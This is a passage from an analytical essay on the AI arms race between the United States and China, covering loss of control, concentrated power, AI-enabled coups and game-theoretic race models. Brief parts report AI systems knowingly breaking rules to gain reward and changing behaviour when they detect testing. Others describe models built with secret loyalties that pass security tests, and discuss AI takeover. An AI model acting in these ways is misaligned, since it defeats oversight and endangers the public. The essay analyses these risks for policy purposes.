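Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing endangers safety. A developer can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, which safety research gradually raises. Tests can show that a developer is about to exceed that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer can then stop. Racing makes it hard to stop, which makes much of today's safety research less valuable.

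Racing also leaves less time for research on how to control AI. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their own work, before a more capable one replaces it. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, they have probably learned less about how to control it.

Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slower development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical work. But addressing some of the dangers requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, and better models do not speed up legislation or negotiation much. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

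Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to give a decisive military advantage should worry more about losing control of it, though they take no position on how likely that is. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. If a rival is only slightly behind, AI could give such an advantage only in a fast takeoff, which they and Alexander think would make control harder to keep.

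Current AI systems provide some of the evidence that control could fail. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. They add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. These findings show that developers do not fully control today's models, but they don't establish how a superintelligence would behave. Mateusz quotes a critic who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone finishes. That description fits only if control would almost certainly fail. If the winner had a reasonable chance of keeping control, racing would be a gamble, and its value would depend on the odds and on what would happen without racing.

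Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people who directed it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman warn that this would make a coup far more likely. They doubt that a system built quickly and in secret would preserve the democracy it was meant to defend.

### "Then what?"

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing exactly what they would do if they won, and why they expect a government to do it. In Gwern's scenario, the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. Its success would show every other government that AGI is possible, and they would hurry to copy it, steal it or build their own. Unless the United States used its lead to stop them, it would soon face the rival AGI it had raced to avoid.

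The options Gwern lists are unattractive. The United States could hack China's AI programmes, seek UN approval for air strikes on the Chinese mainland, or share its AGI with China to placate it. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of fast growth. He argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow, which in theory might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

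The post *Contain and Verify*, by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, describes what a lasting victory would require. The United States would have to keep China from ever reaching certain capabilities and be able to confirm that China had stopped trying. Having better AI than China would not be enough, because a Chinese AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time would still be a serious threat.

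Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States negotiate from strength, using whatever lead remained after safety work to set up an international safety regime. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also recommends a longer American lead, to gain time and leverage, along with technology for verifying agreements. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several things to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose a war with losses Americans could bear. The American government would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A smaller lead might still win concessions in ordinary talks, but any agreement would need the same inspections as one reached before the race, and American leverage would shrink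 as China caught up.

A country could instead use its lead to defend itself, by repairing its software and protecting its networks and power grid. Judging by Mythos Preview, this would bring real benefits. But it would not stop China from reaching AGI, and the most ambitious defences would worsen the security dilemma. A missile shield that could stop every Chinese warhead, for example, would deprive China of its nuclear deterrent. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that building more chips and bigger models in a winner-takes-all contest only brings the crash closer. Defences that threaten nobody, such as more secure software, are useful whichever country leads, so they give a country reason to invest in AI but little reason to race.

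Brose's view of AI suggests another answer, that the lead would grow. A country a year ahead might be five years ahead by the time its rival reached AGI. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of AI speeding up its own development. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no single improvement need be decisive, so domination might require a lead of many steps. Theft, sabotage or missile strikes on data centres could wipe out such a lead. Very fast improvement might overcome these obstacles, but it would also make the AI hardest to control, and a country gains no advantage from an AI it cannot control.

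Of these answers, only a growing lead would give the United States a lasting victory without China's consent, and it is also the most dangerous to pursue. Supporters who expect a lasting contest can answer Gwern more easily, because they can value an extra year of safety work or better defences without claiming that it decides the contest. Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months rests partly on this reasoning, which cannot justify as much risk as a permanent victory might.

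### When only one side holds back

The main reply to these critics is that restraint by one country does not remove the dangers. If the United States held back and China raced, China would have the lead and could still lose control of its AI, in which case Americans would suffer along with everyone else. War would still be possible, but the United States would be the country tempted to strike first.

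Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reply succeeds. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also estimates a 20% chance that, if it stops, China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will build, because 10% is the smaller risk.

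The critics first answer that the 20% is not fixed. If American restraint made China less likely to build, and the figure fell below 10%, the same government would choose to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on this point because they think a country is much less likely to race if its rival does not. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic.

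Most of the critics therefore want both countries to hold back together. The Institute for Law & AI says that racing would be against both countries' interests even if neither were ahead. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* proposes a shared AI programme under international oversight. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement not to build superintelligence, which they argue each side would prefer to keep if it trusted the other to keep it too. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Each side could watch for the huge data centres that the other would need, and imperfect checks might be enough because neither would gain much by cheating. They admit that checking would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with far fewer chips.

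Threats could also restrain both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a system in which each country is ready to sabotage any project that nears superintelligence. This system might buy time for an agreement, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers work without large, visible data centres. If projects became too secure to sabotage, the only remaining threat might be a missile strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether such threats are worth the risk of war.

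Some forms of restraint make sense without an agreement and don't require Americans to stop building AI while China continues. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, safety measures would reduce the United States' lead too little to matter. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race, do more safety research on its own, and give useful results to its rivals, since no country gains if a rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

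The worse extinction is compared with defeat, the stronger the case for stopping alone. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and do not rely on it, but a milder version can still change the answer in their example. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole 20% risk from holding back is a risk of Chinese domination, and that domination would be 40% as bad as extinction for an American nurse. Holding back is then as bad for her as an 8% risk of extinction, which is less than the 10% risk from building. On those numbers, she should want her country to stop even if China does not, while a government that cares as much about its own survival as about humanity's should want to build.

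## The case that concentrated ownership matters more than nationality

Officials and investors have an obvious stake in an American lead, but the gain for people who hold neither office nor shares is less clear. How a country divides its existing wealth offers a rough guide. The United States has had the world's largest economy for decades, and many Americans are still poor, so national wealth does not reach everyone by itself. Wealth from advanced AI may be shared even less equally, because today's division dates from a time when employers needed workers.

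Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, warned in an October 2026 newspaper column that a handful of super-wealthy people could use the AI they control to end democracy and set up a global police state, "the North Korean model gone global". Such people could come from any country. Basu accepts that AI systems could turn on their makers, but he finds a takeover by the super-rich more realistic. He proposes a special wealth tax on the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes, partly because an oligarch with swarms of AI agents could become more powerful than most governments.

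Basu wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, but he sees no reason to develop AI at full speed even if the talks fail. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while no other country had them, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union built its own. By the same logic, AI might be safer in the hands of several countries than of one. But the comparison addresses only part of Basu's fear, because a rival's weapons can deter a government from attacking abroad but do not stop it from oppressing its own people.

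The column also doesn't explain how someone who owns powerful AI would come to rule with it. Other writers have described three ways ordinary people could lose their influence over the powerful, only one of which requires anyone to seize power.

### Owners who no longer need workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two self-interested reasons for states and companies to look after people. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A state that taxes wages earns more when its citizens are educated and free to start businesses, so it pays for schools, roads and courts. A software company that competes for scarce engineers offers them high salaries and free meals.

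AI could remove the financial reason to employ people in stages. Drago and Laine imagine a system that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a company's junior staff, and does one employee's work for $10,000 a year. Most companies would at first hire fewer people, then later use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs. Better systems would then replace the managers, and in some companies perhaps the executives too. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to competitors that did not. Regulation, trade unions and cautious managers could all slow this down, and manual work would probably last longer because robots lag behind software.

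Governments would also collect less income tax as people lost their wages, and more revenue from AI companies and the businesses that sell them land, energy and chips. The state would get no financial return from schooling a child who will never earn a taxable wage. Drago and Laine use this point to argue that parents' desire for human teachers wouldn't be enough to preserve teaching jobs, since someone also has to pay the salaries.

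The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would see it as a sign of the intelligence curse if AI companies came to supply a share more like the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil.

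Much of the economy could run without spending by ordinary consumers. Companies can sell to each other and to governments, and rich owners may want enormous projects, such as settling Mars.

Rivalry between countries makes the problem harder to fix. If one state taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, it could fall behind a state that left the money with the companies. A government could therefore later use the argument for building AI quickly to justify spending less on its own people.

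Every government with AI that can replace workers would face this incentive, whatever its political system, but Drago and Laine expect governments to respond differently. Some autocrats have paid for welfare because they feared a revolt. Surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear, so Drago and Laine expect autocracies to give in to the curse, and they call democracy "likely a necessary precondition" for escaping it. They think people would also need AI tools that make their own work more valuable, and institutions strong enough to withstand the change in incentives. They don't trust a single winner with good intentions either, because if the winner or a successor became corrupt, nobody could remove them.

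Governments do support many people who will never again pay much tax, such as pensioners, who vote in large numbers. If votes still influence governments after work has lost its value, the second of Drago and Laine's reasons could largely replace the first.

### Institutions that stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that votes would remain effective. They argue that people influence the economy and the state explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because both have always needed human work and so have had to meet at least some human needs. The implicit influence may be larger, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

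Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because they want wages, and the customer can pay for it because she earns wages too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so people's abilities and wants guide most of what the economy produces. If AI did the work, workers would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those workers want.

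The state depends on people for taxes, security and law. Soldiers can refuse orders, as Amodei observes, and judges and officials use their own judgement when they apply the rules. A government that relied on AI instead would need fewer taxpayers and face fewer refusals. Its laws might also become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI. Elections could continue, but the winners would rely on AI to advise them on laws, draft them and carry them out.

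Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower than a competitor that does not, and so will an army. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states among the pressures that would lead governments to hand over decisions to AI. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

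People could live comfortably on welfare or dividends, with less crime and better public services than today, and still be unable to change what their government does. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They use the term absolute disempowerment for a scenario in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

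Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power could pass to AI systems, leaving even the owners with little control. This complicates the worry about concentrated ownership. If so, giving every citizen shares in AI companies would spread the income without putting people back in charge of decisions.

Both democracies and autocracies rely on people at every level, so Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressures on both. A democracy starts with more explicit controls, and its voters could pass laws that keep people in important jobs while they still have influence. But such laws would put it at a disadvantage against a country without them, which a government in a race would find hard to accept.

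*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep some of their implicit influence. The scenario also requires institutions to keep replacing people after the harm is obvious. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions might do so, because pressure in one area undermines resistance in another. They also say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

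### Seizing power without followers

A small group could also take power on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, take over a state. As with automated repression, the plotters would no longer need help from people who might refuse or expose them.

Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to keep the new parliament from meeting. Some officers will probably refuse, and the others know they may go to prison if the coup fails. If the army is mostly drones that take orders only from the president's office, nobody in the chain of command can refuse.

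Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to this situation:

- A head of government or military commander could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- The leaders of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into their models. A military robot might pass every security test and still obey the people who trained it when they called on it.
- A few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use its help with weapons, hacking, strategy and persuasion to gain power until they were able to stage a coup.

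Any of these routes could lead to a coup while most voters still had jobs and paid taxes, because AI would only have to replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires.

Davidson and his co-authors think a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. What ordinary people would lose depends more on the country. Americans would lose elections and courts that can remove or restrain a leader. People in China have no national elections to lose, but their current rulers still depend on officials and soldiers, while a group that controlled an automated state would not.

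The proposed safeguards include checking models for secret loyalties, giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. A race makes these harder to maintain. If a government gathered its best researchers and most of its chips into one secret programme to beat a rival, few outsiders could inspect the models, and no other project would have AI good enough to resist a coup.

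### A strong claim and a weak claim

The fear that a small group will own AGI can lead to two claims. The strong claim is that ordinary people would be equally badly off whichever country's elite owned it. The weak claim is that the owners' nationality matters less than the concentration of power.

Drago and Laine expect democracies to have a better chance of escape, which contradicts the strong claim. The theory of coups does not support the claim either, because a mechanism that could work in both countries may still be more likely, or do more harm, in one of them.

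A table with invented numbers shows what the weak claim does and does not imply. It gives the loss to a nurse in Ohio in four situations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Many people share control of AGI | A few people control AGI |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 0 | 60 |
| Chinese lead | 20 | 70 |

Concentrated ownership leaves her 60 points worse off if America leads and 50 points worse off if China leads. A change of leading country leaves her at most 20 points worse off. Ownership therefore matters more to her than nationality, as the weak claim says, but nationality still matters, so the strong claim is false.

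But which country leads may also affect how likely concentration is. Suppose the chance is 40% under an American lead and 80% under a Chinese one. Her expected loss is then 24 under an American lead and 60 under a Chinese one. She can accept the weak claim and still have a good reason to want her own country ahead.

Now suppose that the United States can win only by putting its AI into a few hands, which raises the chance of concentration there from 40% to 90%. The nurse's expected loss under an American lead rises to 54, only 6 points less than under a Chinese one. If *R* in the earlier calculation is taken as the extra loss under a rival's lead compared with an American one, hers has fallen from 36 to 6, so racing has to be much safer to be worthwhile for her. The weak claim therefore counts against racing mainly to the extent that racing concentrates power.

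### Whether law and votes would hold

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that law, rights and democracy do not simply approve whatever the owners of capital want. Property is itself a legal right. A company owns a data centre because courts and police will enforce its claim, and the legislature that wrote the law can also tax the company, regulate it or break it up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining. People who lose their jobs can also still vote. If these protections hold, a few people could own nearly all the AI companies without being able to decide everything for everyone else.

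Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* makes the related argument that a permanent underclass is unlikely to emerge in the United States, because AI profits would enlarge the tax base and voters would have some power over how Congress spent the money. These protections are mostly domestic. A translator in Nairobi who loses her customers to an American AI company, for example, cannot vote for the Congress that taxes it.

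Nationality matters here because a person's protection depends on whether the owners answer to a government she can help remove, a point the arms-race argument tends to miss. An American victory might give the nurse in Ohio a claim on the profits, but neither an American nor a Chinese victory would give the translator one. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside both countries. Some may still have strong reasons to prefer one winner, such as fear of invasion or of a local dictator who buys surveillance tools, but few can expect a share of either country's gains by right.

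A possible reply to Krier, based on Kulveit and colleagues' account, is that law protects people partly because people make, interpret and enforce it. The government that broke up Standard Oil did not rely on the company to do its work. A future government might depend on an AI company for defence, tax collection and drafting laws, and would find that company much harder to break up. Drago and Laine accept that governments and cultures have great inertia, but think economic incentives shape societies in the long run.

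The two sides may therefore be talking about different periods. While most voters still work and most soldiers are human, a legislature can pass laws on ownership, taxation and the military use of AI, and expect people to enforce them. That gives ordinary people in a democracy an advantage that people in China lack, and Krier's objection is convincing for that period. It becomes less convincing if the laws come only after the government no longer needs its citizens.

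### Whether the owners would be safe

Others doubt that even the rich would stay in charge. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, published in June 2026, Fernando Borretti argues that shares in an AI company would not protect their owners for long. He assumes AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. In his scenario, machines do everything useful, the state enforces the law, and a small group of owners contributes nothing.

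In a serious war, the state would want the owners' factories. The owners could go to court, but they would have no army, and their wealth would consist of legal titles that the state enforces. Governments today have a reason to respect property, since people work and invest less if they expect the state to take the proceeds, but an obedient AI would keep building missiles for whoever owned the factory. The LessWrong post *against the permanent underclass* predicts that returns on capital will rise sharply, but also questions how the owners could make their position permanent without someone to protect their property and keep the computers running.

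Borretti expects AI to replace the officials next. He argues that people sleep, get tired and decide slowly, so a state that let AI command its forces would beat one that waited for its president's orders. He compares the contest to one between a democracy of dolphins and an autocracy of humans, where the humans' far greater intelligence would make the political systems irrelevant. If he is right, even the strong claim understates the problem, since neither the owners' nationality nor their wealth would matter in the end.

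In Borretti's story, workers lose their place first, then owners, then officials. That order matters to the people living through it, even if AI might eventually displace the human elite too. The elite could rule for years or decades before then, which is long enough to fill much of a working life.

Borretti's story also assumes that owners and the state stay separate. But a company that secretly made the army's AI loyal to itself would have the army that Borretti thinks owners lack. If officials seized the companies instead, they would themselves be a small group in control of AGI. In either case the danger comes from who controls the systems, and changing who legally owns the companies does little to reduce it.

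Borretti admits that he cannot prove his starting assumption. An economy in which people kept some productive work might do better than one run entirely by machines, and he invites someone to show that this is likely. His final step also depends on conflict, because states remove people from command to beat other states that have done so. Rivals would ease that pressure if they agreed to keep people in command and each could check that the other was complying. On this one point, people who own shares in AI companies would want the same thing as people who don't.

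## Does rivalry force everyone to build?

Rivals will keep an agreement to hold back from building AGI only if each would rather keep it than break it. Premise 1 of the arms-race argument, that rivals will build AGI whatever we do, implies that they would break it. Game theory can show what governments would have to believe for premise 1 to hold, but not how they will actually act.

### How fear of disaster changes the game

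*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which ruins both countries. Pausing makes development completely safe but only slows it, so one country eventually wins even if both pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and, in the winner-takes-all version of the model, a safe defeat is worth 0. Loss of control is worth −*C*, so a higher *C* means a worse disaster.

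Suppose the two countries are equally capable. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. When *C* is 1, racing against a country that pauses therefore has a payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. The table gives all the payoffs for this case, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| *C* = 1 | China pauses | China races |
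|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| United States races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

The United States does better by racing, whether China pauses (0.57 rather than 0.50) or races (0.28 rather than 0.06). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and premise 1 holds.

Now suppose that both governments think losing control would be much worse, so that *C* is 4.

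| *C* = 4 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| United States races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

If China pauses, the United States does better to pause too, because the higher odds of winning no longer outweigh the risk. If China races, the United States still does better to race. This is a stag hunt, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so premise 1 fails.

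The game changes because the two governments changed their minds about how bad loss of control would be compared with defeat. The formulas give a prisoner's dilemma while *C* is below about 1.6, and a stag hunt from there up to about 8.9. Above 8.9, a country does better to pause even if its rival races. Within the stag hunt, the more a country fears loss of control, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will pause. When *C* is 2, the United States should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that China will, but when *C* is 4, it needs to be only 31% sure.

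Beliefs about how likely the disaster is can have the same effect. If the same gain in speed carried a 20% risk of losing control instead of 15%, the first table would become a stag hunt, with *C* still at 1. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree by much more than five percentage points. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave a catastrophic outcome at least a 10% chance, and the rest gave it a lower one.

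The thresholds also depend on the model's other assumptions. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the losing country still gets 0.3 from a safe defeat, the stag hunt begins at a *C* of about 0.8. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty has a similar effect, because a government that is unsure whether a sprint would win has less reason to sprint. With that doubling, a country does better to pause whatever its rival does once *C* passes about 2.2.

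This analysis partly supports Anthropic's argument that a large lead would let the United States slow down. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 95% of the time when both make the same choice. That country does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, even if *C* is close to zero. But a large lead also makes the rival less willing to pause. The country behind keeps racing unless *C* is above about 3.9, because racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance of winning from 5% to 19%.

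The model assumes that a pause removes all risk. If some risk remained, pausing would be worth less. Roussel and colleagues accept that there is little room for a pause at present, but think that room is growing because governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite researchers' open letters, the Bletchley summit on AI safety and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before Trump dismissed the idea of robots taking over the world as a hoax. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

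### When each side gains by breaking its word

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the rivalry between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Suppose the multiple is 1 and moving money from safety to capability adds 10 points. The country gains those 10 points whether or not its rival also moves money, so it moves the money. The rival does the same, and both cut safety to the minimum without either becoming more secure.

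The dilemma arises when governments measure their security by how capable they are relative to their rivals. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that cuts safety also raises its own risk of disaster, and if it fears that disaster enough, it no longer wants to cut. The disagreement is therefore about what governments want. A government will race if it cares mainly about its position relative to its rival, but may not if it also fears a shared disaster.

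Catalini and colleagues see a related problem inside the economy. A company that uses AI without checking what it does keeps the profits while everyone else bears much of the risk, so the company's own *C* can be far lower than the public's.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker case, a "suicide region" in which two countries race even though each expects a net loss, because leading is still better than following. The second table shows a similar situation. If both countries race, each expects a payoff of −0.18, which is worse than a safe defeat, yet neither gains by stopping alone.

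The same paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This objection is strong in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side still gains by breaking its promise. In a stag hunt, a believable promise may be enough, since neither side wants to break it. Penalties can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If trade sanctions lowered the payoff of a country that raced by 0.10, racing against a country that paused would be worth 0.47 in the first table, less than the 0.50 from pausing. But someone would have to detect the racing and impose the sanctions.

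### How much safety a race leaves

A developer can cut its precautions a little at a time, so the choice between racing and pausing is a simplification. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this kind of race between *n* teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds the first AI, and disaster follows with probability 1 − *s*, using the winner's *s*.

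A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both start at a safety level of 0.80. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. A victory is worth 0.80 on average, because it might end in disaster, so the team gains 0.008. But the cut also makes winning less safe in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the team loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting until the gain falls to 0.005, at a safety level of 0.50.

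In general, the teams stop at

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams the chance of disaster is 50%, and with five it is 80%. A team among five would win only a fifth of the time, so it bears less of the cost of its own carelessness. Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the danger entirely when there are two teams and reduces it to 60% when there are five. Doubling *μ* has the same effect, because skill then matters more than recklessness.

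Learning about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, as this table shows for *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 67% | 83% |

A team that discovers it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows. With two teams, the average lead is a third of the range of possible capability, so the average safety level is a third of the maximum.

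Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger. But mergers would also leave AI in fewer hands, so making the race safer this way could worsen the concentration of power.

### Rivals that watch each other

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Writing after Amodei's call for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit alone would lead companies to pace themselves. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a company's top speed. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits for good.

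An invented example shows how the result works. Suppose that if both companies raced instead of pacing, each one's profits would grow by an extra 10 percentage points a year. A company that raced while its rival's speed stayed the same would gain an extra 20 points. If racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster, there are three cases:

- Below 10%, both companies race, and no promise to pace holds.
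- Between 10% and 20%, the companies might settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects.
- Above 20%, racing flat out for ever is no longer stable, because a company in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In the middle case, neither company can bring about pacing alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, provided the rival never slows. The companies can sustain pacing if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other stops. This doesn't require goodwill, but each company must believe that the other would carry out the threat.

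Even when the risk is high, companies race if AI is already far enough ahead of safety research, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost them too much profit. Pacing that would have been stable earlier may therefore no longer be possible.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress can make pacing harder. A company that races secretly for six months builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing, so the longer it can hide its progress, the more it gains by cheating. The 2013 result on information differs because no team in *Racing to the Precipice* has promised anything, so a team uses what it learns about its rivals' progress only to decide how much risk to take. Openness about capabilities can therefore help when rivals have a reason to hold back, but it can make things worse when they don't. This supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators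 inside companies, as long as the companies are also committed to pacing.

The only cost of a disaster in this model is lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else. They suggest that their results may apply to the United States and China, though a government's goals are harder to reduce to profit.

### Whose enmity counts

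The payoffs in these models belong to whoever makes the choice, but everyone who has to live with the result has an enmity too.

In an example with invented numbers, racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80% and the chance of disaster from 5% to 15%. For a citizen with enmity *e*, holding back is worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.5*e*), because there is a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and a 50% chance that the rival then wins. Racing is worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.2*e*). Racing is better only for citizens whose *e* is above about 0.33.

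In the earlier example of an official and a wage earner, the official's enmity is 0.5 and the wage earner's is 0.1. A major shareholder in an AI company, who could lose a fortune to a rival, might have an enmity like the official's. If so, racing is worth 0.77 to her and holding back is worth 0.71, so she prefers to race. Racing is worth 0.83 to the wage earner and holding back is worth 0.90, so the wage earner prefers to hold back.

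The threshold depends heavily on what the rival does:

| Assumption about the rival | Chance of being first, holding back → racing | Chance of disaster, holding back → racing | Racing pays if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% → 80% | 5% → 15% | 0.33 |
| Rival is careless if it leads | 50% → 80% | 12% → 15% | 0.11 |
| Rival speeds up in response | 50% → 55% | 5% → 15% | no value up to 1 |

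If the rival would be reckless anyway, as Anthropic fears, holding back does little to reduce the danger, and nearly everyone has a reason to race. But critics of racing expect the rival to speed up in response. In that case racing gains so little that even someone who thinks losing to the rival is as bad as disaster should oppose it. Whether rivals really respond this way has to be judged from evidence about their conduct, because it can't be worked out from the numbers.

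Enmity also determines which of the earlier games a person would be playing. If disaster is worth 0 and victory 1, the table with *C* = 1 describes a country with an enmity of 0.5, and the table with *C* = 4 describes one with an enmity of 0.2. A government with the shareholder's enmity would face a prisoner's dilemma. One that considered defeat a fifth as bad as disaster would face a stag hunt, and could pause if it trusted its rival. A government with the wage earner's enmity of 0.1 would do very slightly better to pause even if its rival raced. So officials who say that rivalry leaves them no choice may be right about their own payoffs but wrong about those of the people they represent.

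Enmity does not necessarily rise with wealth, since a rich investor can own shares in companies on both sides. Estimating how large it is for most people requires evidence about their lives.

### How people and language models play

These models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. In each round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knows which round will be the last.

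*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models and sets out the payoffs. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the players split if they tie. A player also earns points in each round: 2.4 for choosing Unsafe when the other chooses Safe, 2.0 if both choose Unsafe, 1.0 if both choose Safe and 0.6 for choosing Safe when the other chooses Unsafe. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

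In this game, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, each player gains by being slightly more reckless than the other. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and, even at the highest maximum risk, has only a 10% chance of a setback, so their expected score rises to about 99. If both always choose Unsafe at that level of risk, each can expect only about 7.

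Fernández Domingos and Han made two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

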